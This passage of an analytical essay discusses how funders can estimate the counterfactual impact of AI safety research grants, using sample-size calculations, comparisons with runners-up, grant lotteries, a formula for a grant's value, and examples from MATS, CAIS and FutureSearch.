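This is all gross output, and some of it probably didn't depend on the grants. One grantee's paper appeared at a conference in January 2016, six months after the awards, and conferences normally take submissions months in advance. The list also includes both work directly on AI safety, such as a method for training AI systems not to resist interruption, and papers on general problems in statistics and machine learning that other funders might well have supported.

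The institute could have compared the 37 winners with the finalists it turned down. About a quarter of the 300 applicants, or 75 teams, reached the last round, so nearly 40 finalists received no grant. What those teams did next would be the best available evidence of what the winners would have done without the money, but nobody seems to have published it.

### Asking recipients what a programme did for them

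The cheapest alternative is to ask the recipients. MATS, a fellowship that pairs about 120 people at a time with experienced AI safety researchers, surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025. It received 123 responses, analysed 106 of them, and warned that successful alumni who had stayed in touch were more likely to reply. MATS isn't an academic grant, but a survey of professors would have the same problem.

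In most cohorts, at least 90% of respondents reported working for an AI safety organisation. But neither they nor MATS can observe Y(0), their outcome without the programme. In an earlier survey, 78% of respondents said that a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, which groups mild doubt with near certainty. Thomas-Walters also points out that 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen might have entered the field anyway.

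Even a simple count of reasons can be hard to interpret. MATS concluded that alumni credited connections and credentials more than skills, but this holds only if the answers about connections and credentials are counted together. The most common single answer was better research or technical skill, with 32 mentions, compared with 30 for a stronger CV and 24 for professional connections.

Professors have an extra reason to overstate how much a grant helped, because they may want another one from the funder running the survey. A survey can suggest how a grant helped, or identify a project that plainly depended on it, but it can't supply a comparison with what would have happened without the grant.

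### How many researchers a study would need

Even with a good comparison group, a study that counted papers would need far more researchers than AI safety funders support, because the effect of a grant is probably small. Jacob and Lefgren found that an NIH grant added about one paper in five years. The review of six medical studies in *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* gives a similar figure. Over four to five years, average output rose from 15.0 to 17.6 papers among winners and from 11.3 to 12.9 among rejected applicants, so winners' output rose by one paper more.

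The next step is to ask how much researchers differ from one another. Among NIH applicants, the standard deviation was about 16 papers. If a study compares two groups of n researchers, their averages will differ by chance even if the grants do nothing, and the typical size of that chance difference (the standard error) is

16 × √(2 ÷ n)

By convention, a difference is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. A true effect of exactly that size would pass the test only half the time, because chance would push the observed difference below the threshold as often as above it. To pass 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. So

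smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × 16 × √(2 ÷ n)

Setting the effect to one paper and solving for n gives 2 × 2.8² × 16², or about 4,000 researchers in each group.

Adjusting for researchers' past output can reduce the required sample, since prolific researchers tend to stay prolific. *A simple sample size formula for analysis of covariance* (Borm, Fransen and Lemmens, 2007) shows that if earlier measurements explain a share R² of the variance in the outcome, a randomised trial needs only 1 − R² times as many people. If past papers explain 70% of the variance in later papers, the sample falls from 4,000 to 1,200. That assumes a correlation of about 0.84, which is optimistic. In the paper's example, a trial of arthritis drugs, the correlation was 0.7, which would cut the sample only by about half.

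The table applies the same formula to groups of different sizes.

| Researchers in each group | Smallest detectable effect | If past output explains 70% of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 12 papers | 7 papers |
| 37 | 10 papers | 6 papers |
| 200 | 4.5 papers | 2.5 papers |
| 1,200 | 1.8 papers | 1 paper |
| 4,000 | 1 paper | 0.5 papers |

Schmidt Sciences funded 27 AI safety projects in 2025. If it compared 27 winners with 27 runners-up, it would probably miss any effect smaller than about 12 papers per applicant. For comparison, unsuccessful NIH applicants published only about 14 papers each in five years. Coefficient Giving's technical team makes more than 200 grants a year, but many go to nonprofits rather than academic researchers.

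A small study can also mislead when it finds a significant effect. With 27 in each group, a difference has to exceed about 8.5 papers to be significant. If the true effect is one paper, any significant positive result will overstate it more than eightfold. If the two groups are equal, the result will still be compatible with a gain or a loss of eight papers. The funder should publish that range, because many readers will take "no significant effect" to mean that the grants didn't work.

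A grant's effect is harder to detect when runners-up can get money from other funders. Suppose a grant adds one paper compared with having no grant, but half of the runners-up get equivalent money elsewhere. The average difference between the groups then falls to half a paper. That is the right estimate of what the funder's own decision changed, but detecting a difference half as large takes four times the sample, or 16,000 researchers in each group.

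### Why a change of direction may be easier to see

Professors publish very different amounts for reasons that have little to do with any one grant, such as the size of their groups. Whether a professor works on AI safety at all is a simpler outcome, and a safety grant targets it directly. If a share p₁ of winners and p₂ of runners-up are doing safety research a few years later, the number needed in each group is roughly

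n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

If 60% of winners and 30% of runners-up had the outcome being measured, a study would need about 40 researchers in each group to detect the difference. One large funding round could supply that many.

The sample is small only because the assumed gap is large. If the shares were 50% and 40%, the study would need about 380 in each group. Mancuso and Broström's Swedish study is a reason to expect a small gap, because winners and rejected applicants moved towards the funder's topic at similar rates. AI safety calls also attract people who already do safety research, and a grant can't move them into it. The evaluator could restrict the comparison to applicants with no earlier safety papers, though this would shrink the sample. The evaluator would also have to apply the tests for relabelling to both groups.

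### Comparing winners with runners-up

The Alignment Project already has suitable groups to compare, because the UK AI Security Institute turned down 41 of the proposals it had shortlisted. That is about enough runners-up to detect a gap of 30 percentage points between funded and rejected proposals.

Studies of other funding programs have followed up applicants after the funding decision. *The Effect of Public Funding on Research Output* (Gush, Jaffe and colleagues) compared funded and unfunded teams behind 1,263 proposals that reached the second round of New Zealand's Marsden Fund between 2003 and 2008, using the panels' rankings to adjust for quality. For *Impact of funding on biomedical research*, Decullier and Chapuis (2006) wrote to the researchers behind 142 proposals that a committee in Lyon had considered in 1997. They asked whether each study had started, finished and led to a publication,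 and got information on 80% of the proposals. An AI safety funder should ask runners-up the same questions, because if a project started without the grant, it didn't need the grant to happen.

Reviewers ranked the winners higher for a reason, so the winners might have published more than the rejected applicants even without the grants. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* analyzed funded grants with scores in the best 20 percentiles and found that each percentile point worse was associated with about 0.13 fewer papers. At that rate, a ten-point gap would mean 1.3 fewer papers, which is more than the effect the study is meant to detect. The evaluator therefore has to adjust for the scores or use only proposals close to the cutoff, as in a regression discontinuity.

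Alignment Project staff helped everyone on the shortlist, including the 41 runners-up, improve their plans and budgets before the final decision. If that help led some runners-up to go ahead with their projects, comparing the runners-up with the grant recipients would understate the effect of the whole programme, though it would still be a fair test of the effect of the money.

A third problem is that runners-up resemble the weakest winners more than the strongest ones. One commenter on Thomas-Walters's audit, who has worked with the training programme ML4Good, said the programme exists mainly for the best three people in a class of 15, who may have more impact than the other 12 combined. Replying to another commenter's similar concern, Thomas-Walters argued that the best people are also the most likely to get AI safety jobs without help. Nobody has the data to settle this. The comparison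 near the cutoff is still more useful to a funder deciding whether to expand, because it concerns the marginal grant.

Funders already hold most of the data, but applicants submitted it to compete for a grant. Thomas-Walters recommends asking on the application form for consent to use the data in research, or doing a formal privacy assessment for past rounds. The funder should also announce which outcomes it will measure, and its methods, before anyone sees the results. Otherwise it could run the analysis privately and publish only if it liked the results.

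### Lotteries among near-equal proposals

A lottery removes the reviewers' preferences from the final selection. The funder rejects weak proposals, funds any that are clearly outstanding, and draws the remaining winners at random from a group it can't confidently rank. Winners and losers of the draw then differ only by chance.

The case for doing this is that reviewers are poor at distinguishing between proposals of similar quality. In the NIH analysis, percentile scores accounted for only about 1% of the variance in the productivity of funded grants. All of those proposals had scored well, so the result doesn't show whether reviewers can spot bad ones. The evidence from AI safety is more limited. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior researchers and later reassessed them. The senior researcher had initially rated the two strongest performers "somewhat above average"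 and "below average".

Some funders already award grants by lottery. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) reports that the Health Research Council of New Zealand was the first major government agency to do so, for its Explorer Grants. The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences in the UK, uses a lottery for grants of up to £10,000. Its *Partial randomisation trial extended* reports that applications rose from about 600 to over 1,100 a round after the lottery was introduced, and that around 60% of applications pass the quality check and enter the draw. In the 2025–26 round, the Academy made 244 awards from more than 1,200 applications. If 60% passed again, nearly 500 qualified applicants lost the draw, and they would make a good comparison group.

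These results cover who applies but don't yet show what the grants achieved. The rise in applications also has a downside, since most of the extra applicants spent time on proposals that weren't funded.

An AI safety funder's lottery would include far fewer people. Suppose the funder receives 100 good proposals, funds the best 20 outright and picks 10 of the next 20 by lottery. Each round would add 10 researchers to the funded group and 10 to the unfunded group, so reaching 40 in each would take four rounds. Several funders could get there sooner by running the same kind of lottery and combining their results, but they would learn little about any one funder from the pooled estimate.

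Applicants who lose the lottery could still get money from another funder, as in any of these designs. A lottery may also change the effect of a grant, because other funders learn less about a professor from an award made by chance than from an ordinary one. The study could therefore miss any benefit from signalling quality. A commenter on the audit suggested giving the losers a certificate showing that they had qualified, which would at least give both groups the same evidence of quality.

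Kidd objected to randomising entry to MATS because its mentors volunteer their time and want the strongest fellows, and because results would take 6 to 18 months and he expects artificial general intelligence within a few years. The first objection hardly applies to a grant for a professor's own project. The second is stronger, but if the funder can't tell which proposals are better, it loses very little by choosing at random.

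### Staggered starts

A funder that doesn't want to turn anyone away could give every winner a grant but randomize the start dates. Half might begin in January and the rest a year later, so the second group serves as a comparison while it waits.

If grants start at staggered times, researchers who have started can be compared with those still waiting, but only until the second group starts. Most papers take longer than that, so staggered starts are best for outcomes that change quickly, such as whether a professor has hired a student or dropped another project. Those waiting may also weaken the comparison by borrowing from other grants, hiring early or beginning the project anyway because they know the money is coming. A year's delay could do harm if the research is urgent.

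### The FTX collapse and other accidents

Sometimes an accident deprives some researchers of funding that similar researchers receive. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had been funding AI safety research, went bankrupt in November 2022. Some grantees lost money they were counting on, for reasons unrelated to their work. An evaluator could compare them with grantees who had already been paid in full.

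The collapse of FTX also took up other funders' time. One Open Philanthropy grantmaker reported that a contact suggested several promising academics in November and December 2022, but the grantmaker was working full time on applications from people who had lost FTX funding. That work eased off in January, and the grantmaker planned to approach several of the academics in the second quarter of 2023. A study could compare the suggested academics with similar ones whom Open Philanthropy had approached before the collapse.

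Neither comparison cleanly isolates the effect of funding. Open Philanthropy offered support to people who had lost FTX grants, so many may have had only a short gap in funding, and the strongest may have been the most likely to get support. The delay in approaching academics lasted only months, and it wasn't purely accidental, since the grantmaker thought that doubts about the value of academic research had probably contributed to it. OpenAI also released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX failed, which makes any comparison of researchers before and after the failure almost worthless.

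Another accidental comparison arose in 2023. In a comment on *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, the fund said it had put roughly the bottom 40% of grants above its funding bar on hold because it was unsure of its income. Simply comparing these grants with the rest would be biased because they were the lowest rated. With the ratings, an evaluator could compare applicants just above and just below the cutoff for the hold, but the sample would be small.

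### What to measure, and when

A study of AI safety grants should probably wait about five years before making its final comparison. In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) followed American federal grants from 2011 for 14 years and found that output typically peaks two to four years after the start. About half of the NSF grants and a third of the NIH grants produced at least half of their papers within the first two years. Early output also predicted later output, so a check after two years is worthwhile. Machine learning grants may produce papers faster, but these figures don't show by how much.

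The MATS survey shows how timing can distort a comparison. About 74% of respondents from the sixth and seventh cohorts had published something since the programme, compared with 36% from the eighth. This is probably because the eighth cohort had had less time to publish, not because the fellowship got worse.

Extra papers are also becoming weaker evidence of extra research, because AI reduces the work of writing them. Qian and colleagues cite large-scale evidence that the number of papers posted on the major preprint platforms, before journal review, rose sharply as language models spread.

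A general rise in output would invalidate a comparison of grantees before and after their awards, but it would not bias a comparison between winners and runners-up if it affected both equally. It could also add noise to any study. If the standard deviation doubled to 32 papers, detecting one extra paper would take about 16,000 researchers in each group instead of 4,000. Grants that include AI credits could also raise the number of papers without adding as much research.

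The evidence from federal grants is less dramatic. Qian and colleagues estimated how much AI had shaped the wording of award summaries. At the NIH, awards whose summaries showed heavy AI involvement produced about 5% more papers than those with little, but not significantly more highly cited ones. They detected no difference at the NSF. These are early associations for grants that began in 2023 and 2024, and researchers may use AI more for projects that would have produced papers quickly anyway.

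An evaluator could instead ask experts to judge each researcher's best safety paper without telling them who won a grant. This method doesn't reward thin papers, and it can detect an improvement in quality even if the number of papers stays the same. But the experts may disagree. Kidd notes that AI safety researchers still dispute whether training models on human feedback, one of the field's best-known methods, has been good or bad for safety.

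Funders care most about outcomes such as an AI developer adopting a grantee's method, but these are rare. *The impact paradox* (2026), an evaluation of British research on intellectual disability, had funding figures for 32 projects, of which only five had influenced UK national guidelines. It found no significant link between the size of a grant and its influence on guidelines, but estimated its chance of detecting one at most at about 22%. An AI safety funder with 30 grants would face the same problem, and would do better to record each case of adoption and investigate how it came about than to compare the totals.

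## Judging additionality before a grant is made

A funder has to decide on a grant years before anyone could measure its effect, and most grants will never be part of a study large enough to measure it. The funder can still make a rough estimate with the formula for the value of a grant:

ΔV = (1 − p)(V_safety − V_alternative) + p·V_freed

Here p is the chance that another funder would have paid for the project. The three values are the value of the safety project, the value of what the same people would otherwise have done, and the value of what the other funder does with the money it saves.

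### A worked example

Suppose a professor asks a foundation for $500,000 over three years to study whether language models conceal their reasoning. The money would pay for two doctoral students and computing. The NSF's graduate fellowship is worth $46,000 a year, including $12,000 for the university, according to *Training across the academy* (Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and D'Agostino, 2021). At that rate the students would cost $276,000, leaving $224,000 for computing and overhead.

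The grantmaker sets the value of the project at 100 and judges everything else against it. Without the grant, the group would probably do ordinary robustness research, which she values at 30. The professor has also applied to a federal agency, and the grantmaker guesses that this gives her a 40% chance of getting the money elsewhere. If the agency saved its $500,000, its next award would be worth 50. So

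ΔV = 0.6 × (100 − 30) + 0.4 × 50 = 42 + 20 = 62

A foundation that claimed credit for the whole project would report 100. The next table varies the guess about p, first assuming that freed money is worth 50 and then that it is worth nothing.

| Chance that another funder would have paid | Value of the grant if freed money is worth 50 | Value if freed money is wasted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 68 | 63 |
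| 0.4 | 62 | 42 |
| 0.8 | 54 | 14 |

A large error in p hardly matters if the other funder spends its savings well, but if it wastes them, the same error can make a poor grant look good.

To decide, the grantmaker has to compare the result with the value of the foundation's marginal grants. Suppose $500,000 spent on marginal grants is worth 50, calculated the same way. If freed money is also worth 50, as it could be with a like-minded funder, the professor's grant is better at any p below 100%. If freed money is worth nothing, the professor's grant is better only when p is below about 29%. The grantmaker may therefore want to ask who the other funder is before estimating how likely it is to pay.

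The group's alternative work can matter more than either. If the professor would have done most of the safety project anyway on her existing budget, V_alternative might be 80 instead of 30. That would reduce the value of the grant from 62 to 32, even if the freed money is well spent.

### Evidence for each guess

The best evidence about p, the chance that the applicant would get funding elsewhere, is a list of their pending applications, with the amounts, decision dates and how much of the work overlaps. If two applications each had an independent 25% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 44%. The actual chance is probably lower, because reviewers at both agencies will tend to like or dislike the same proposal.

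The foundation can check its estimate of p against what happened to similar proposals it rejected. If 12 of 30 found money elsewhere, p is around 40%, though with so few cases anything from about 25% to 58% is plausible. The professor's chance may be higher if the rejected proposals were weaker than hers. The foundation should separately count projects that went ahead with no new money, since they are evidence about V_alternative.

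Old figures can mislead when public budgets change. AIMBE (2026), an association of biomedical engineers that campaigns for more NSF funding, counts 8,377 NSF grants in fiscal 2025, 21% fewer than the year before. If computer science grants fell by the same proportion and the number of applications held steady, a professor with a 25% chance of winning an NSF grant in 2024 would have had about a 20% chance in 2025.

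To estimate V_alternative, the grantmaker can read the professor's papers from the years before the call opened. A professor who was already moving towards safety would probably have continued without the grant. The grantmaker can also check whether the department has already admitted the students and guaranteed their funding. If it has, they will do a doctorate either way, and the grant can change only their topic and teaching load. If the professor has yet to recruit them, the grantmaker can ask what other offers her recent recruits turned down.

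V_freed is easiest to judge from the other funder's recent awards in the same programme. To estimate V_safety, several grantmakers could score the project separately before they discuss it.

### Do estimates from biomedicine carry over?

Most measurements of grants' effects come from biomedicine, where a typical NIH project needs a laboratory and several years. Much AI research is smaller and faster. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT. Accepted papers used a median of four GPUs, the chips that run most AI experiments. The first authors surveyed said their projects took about five months on average.

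A group that already owns four GPUs can start a project like that without waiting for a grant, which suggests that additionality is lower for a modest machine learning project than for a biomedical one. But the median probably understates what projects need, because few papers report their GPUs, and 46% of the authors whose papers could be checked had used more than they reported. The survey also can't include projects that nobody started for lack of computing power.

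The same gap affects evidence on whether more computing leads to better research. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, analysed 13,921 papers from three leading language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. A tenfold increase in reported GPU capability was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation rank among papers on the same topic from the same year. But every paper in the data had enough computing to get published, so we can learn little from the result about professors who can't run their experiments at all, for whom a computing grant would matter most.

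AI researchers also have a different set of funders. American universities spent $3.96 billion on computer science research in fiscal 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Higher education R&D expenditures*. The federal government supplied 66% of that money, universities 22%, companies 5% and nonprofits just under 3%, or $110 million. The Department of Defense provided 44% of the federal money for computer science and the NSF 35%, according to the center's *Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures*. Across all fields, by contrast, 55% of federal money came from the health department, which includes the NIH.

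A computer scientist can therefore apply to two large agencies, while a biomedical researcher depends more heavily on one. But she has few other foundations to approach, and both agencies may decline to fund the project she proposed to an AI safety funder. Compared with biomedicine, p could well be higher for robustness research, but it could be lower for a study of whether models scheme against their developers.

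Company money is harder to judge. Companies supply only 5% of American universities' computer science budgets, but they fund a larger share of papers. Among the foundation-model papers that named a type of funder, Hao and colleagues found government money in about 85%, company money in 29% and foundation money in 10%. The budget figures are a better guide to an American professor's alternatives, because the paper counts cover many countries, include research by companies' own staff, and give a small gift the same weight as a large grant.

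The biggest difference may be pay. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to American census records. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study, *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, reports that 68% worked in industry by 2019, up from 48% in 2001. Over the period studied, earnings at the top 1% rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry and from $301,000 to $392,000 in academia (all in 2015 dollars). Researchers who left academia for good published 65% fewer papers a year.

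Young researchers choose early between academia and industry. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) shows that 63% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went to industry in 2024 and 32% to academia, although all the growth in their numbers since 2022 had gone to academia. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) studied people who first submitted a paper to ICLR, a leading AI conference, between 2017 and 2020. It compared those whose papers were accepted with those whose papers had similar ratings but were rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm over the next one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points, with the largest effect for students and postdocs.

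A grant that keeps a postdoc out of industry may add more public research than a biomedical fellowship does, because AI researchers publish much less after they leave academia. But a grant that helps a student publish a good paper may also lead the student to leave for industry sooner. Some students also leave for safety teams at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which aren't among Miserocchi and colleagues' six top firms.

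An NIH grant led to only an estimated one extra paper in five years because established researchers often find another way to do their work. That reason probably applies to AI research too, although the number itself doesn't. In machine learning, it may be even more true of professors with modest projects and less true of young people with industry offers. These are inferences, since none of the studies measured the effect of a grant to an AI researcher.

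### The Center for AI Safety's research years

In July 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published models of what various programmes add to AI safety research. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year's research now by a scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models withstand deliberate attack). The QARYs from one person are

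scientist-equivalence × ability × total over the career of (hours × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI)

A programme's benefit is the number of quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) with the programme minus the number without it. In one comparison case, $250,000 supports a doctoral student for five years of work on trojans, which are hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model. The estimated benefit is 8.7 QARYs.

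An explanation under the post shows roughly where this comes from. The model assumes that the student is 10 times as able as the average researcher and that trojans are 10 times as relevant as robustness, which gives 100. It counts a doctoral student's time as a tenth of a scientist's, and at about half of peak productivity. Over five years, with future research discounted by 20% a year, the rough answer is

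100 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 5 × 0.5 = 12.5

and more exact inputs bring it down to 8.7.

The calculation's only counterfactual assumption is that the student would otherwise have done research irrelevant to safety. If there were an even chance that the student would have studied trojans anyway, the benefit would halve. The calculation also leaves out whether another funder would have paid and how any money freed by the grant would be used, so it can't distinguish a student with no other support from one whose department would have covered the same five years.

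The model's other weights matter just as much. It counts a professor as 10 scientists or 100 doctoral students, so before any adjustment for productivity, moving 2% of an equally able professor's research time onto trojans would be worth as much as two students working on them full time. Nobody measured this ratio, and the post calls its assumptions "first-pass guesses". It also says that plausible views about which topics are relevant could change the results a thousandfold.

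These models are now mainly of historical interest. They predate most of the growth in AI safety funding, and at their own discount rate, a research year in mid-2026 was worth about half as much as one in mid-2023. They are still useful as templates, because a reader who disagrees with an input can change it and see how the results change.

### FutureSearch's forecasts at three levels of funding

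FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* describes a newer attempt to estimate directly what a donation would change. The company used its AI forecaster on 18 AI safety proposals that were open at the end of July 2026. For each, it estimated the chance of a particular outcome by the end of 2028 if the donor gave none, part or all of the money. Each outcome required an outside organisation or official to rely publicly on the project's new work.

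Apart Research is a nonprofit that runs research events and supports new researchers. The forecast chance that two unaffiliated safety organisations or researchers would build on or cite its new research was 37% with no donation, 47% with $200,000 and 59% with the full $820,000.

The difference of 22 percentage points is an estimate of the donation's counterfactual impact on that outcome. The 37% already accounts for other funders stepping in, so the donor doesn't have to estimate p separately. Returns also diminish, since the first $200,000 adds 5 points per $100,000 and the remaining $620,000 adds about 2 points per $100,000.

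Forecasting how much a donation would change a project's chance of success is more useful than forecasting the chance alone. Timaeus, another research nonprofit, had a higher forecast chance than Apart without a donation (46%), but $589,000 raised it by only 3 points. The forecaster also had to predict what the donation would cause, rather than how funded projects usually turn out. Otherwise, the estimate could have included a selection effect, because donors choose projects that already look promising.

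But the difference leaves out much of the formula. It doesn't count the money other funders save, or what Apart's staff would do if the organisation shrank. It counts two minor citations and a major breakthrough as the same success, and excludes anything after 2028. Because each project has its own outcome, 22 points for Apart can't be ranked against 31 points for ControlAI, a campaign group whose outcome was signatures from 250 parliamentarians.

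The forecaster's accuracy is also hard to check. FutureSearch, which sells the forecaster, says it has tested it on thousands of other questions. But each project will end up with only one level of funding, so nobody will see the outcomes at the other two. FutureSearch also gave three of the proposals to a Claude agent, whose estimates with no donation were 4, 16 and 17 points higher than the forecaster's. Two of those gaps are larger than the typical effect of full funding across the 18 proposals, which was 13 points. The two forecasters might still agree about the effect of a donation, but the published comparison doesn't show whether they did.

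A funder can use the method without the software by asking a professor what she would do with none, half or all of the money. Apart Research listed its plans at three funding levels in a 2025 appeal. With $120,000 it would keep some work going but cut staff and all its programmes, $238,700 would keep its research and events running for three months, and $954,800 would carry them into 2026. Applicants have a reason to make the low levels sound bleak, so the funder should later check what those who got half the money actually did.

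### Objections to testing for additionality

If a funder pays only for work that would not otherwise happen, applicants have a reason to hide other funding. A professor who discloses a pending federal application can lose the grant to one who conceals hers. The funder can require disclosure, share information with the few other funders in the field, and take back money that pays for the same work twice, but it will not catch everyone.

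A conditional offer gives applicants less reason to hide other funding prospects. In the worked example, the foundation could promise the $500,000 only if the federal application fails. It would gain 42 from the cases where nobody else pays. In the other 40% of cases, it could spend the money on marginal grants worth 50, which adds 20. The total is 62, compared with 42 for paying outright if the agency would have wasted the money it saved. However, the professor can't promise students a place until the agency decides, and she may put less effort into the federal proposal. The agency might also turn her down if it hears about the foundation's offer.

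A strict rule also penalises the strongest researchers, who usually have the most alternatives. This is a good argument against scoring additionality by itself, but the formula also accounts for the value of the work. Suppose a better professor's project is worth 300, her alternative work is worth 90, and she has an 80% chance of other funding. If the freed money is worth 50, the grant is worth 82, compared with 62 in the original example. If the freed money is worth nothing, both grants are worth 42.

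Staff time is a more practical worry, since the largest funder is short of grantmakers. But many estimates need only a few minutes, because the exact number wouldn't change the decision. In the example, the grantmaker can stop investigating p if the other funder is like-minded, or if p is clearly far from 29%. Automated forecasts are also cheap (FutureSearch's 54 cost $57 in total), but someone would still need to check them, which would take up some of the staff time they save.

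The hardest objection to answer is that judging grants by additionality can make funding unstable. If every funder withdraws whenever another might pay, professors can't plan, and students may avoid a subject whose funding could end halfway through a doctorate. Each refusal could look sensible even if the refusals together shrink the field. In principle, a funder should include stability in its estimate of a grant's counterfactual impact, but an estimate for one grant will miss most of this effect because people respond to a funder's reputation over many years.

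Funders would do better to judge stability across a whole programme. A funder could commit to a group for five years and test additionality only at the start and at renewal. Because "stability" could otherwise justify renewing any grant, the funder should also say who would leave the field without that commitment, and later check whether such people did leave when funding ended.

### Which kinds of grant are most likely to be additional

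A grant's additionality depends partly on whether it pays for students, professors or computers, because what would happen without the grant differs for each. The table's entries are inferences from evidence on other fields and on AI researchers' circumstances, not measured effects of AI safety grants.

| Form of grant | Additionality is probably highest for | Additionality is probably lowest for |
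|---|---|---|
| Fellowship | Postdocs who would otherwise leave public research | Doctoral students with guaranteed funding and a settled topic |
| Project grant | Topics that no other funder wants | Small extensions of a well-funded group's work |
| Academic post | A position the university had no plan to create | A hire the department would have made anyway |
| Computing | Experiments too large for the university's own machines | Experiments that need a few GPUs the group already has |

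The best evidence is on fellowships, though it is old and comes from outside AI safety. Graddy-Reed and colleagues compared winners of the NSF's graduate fellowship from 1995 to 2005 with similar applicants who received an honourable mention but no money. Winning raised the chance of finishing a doctorate by 2.5 percentage points and of taking an academic research job by 4.3 points, but had no significant effect on getting a tenure-track post. Modest effects are unsurprising because most runners-up had paid work as research or teaching assistants.

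Postdocs have less secure alternatives, and Jacob and Lefgren found that NIH postdoctoral fellowships had a larger relative effect on publications than research grants did. *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career*, which studied applicants from 1996 to 2008, found that an NIH fellowship raised the chance of later winning any NIH research award by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points. AI postdocs have better-paid alternatives than biologists do, so a fellowship may persuade fewer of them to stay in academia, but it could make more difference for each person it persuades.

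Funding an academic post could have the longest effect, since a professor may train students for decades. It is also the kind of grant a university can most easily spend on something it already planned to do, so the funder should ask for the department's hiring plan and a commitment to pay the salary later. Stanford HAI reports that computer science enrolment at American four-year universities fell 11% between 2024 and 2025. Posts may be more additional now than a few years ago, because departments with fewer students to teach have less reason to hire on their own.

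A grant for computing is most likely to be additional when it makes a new kind of experiment possible. Hao and colleagues found that studies of pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, used significantly more GPUs than studies of later stages. A safety project that must train models from scratch may therefore depend on a grant more than one that tests finished models.

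A funder can pay for only part of a proposal. If the professor in the worked example has two students whose funding is already guaranteed, but can't afford the chips for her main experiment, the foundation could pay the $224,000 for computing and overhead and let the department fund the students.
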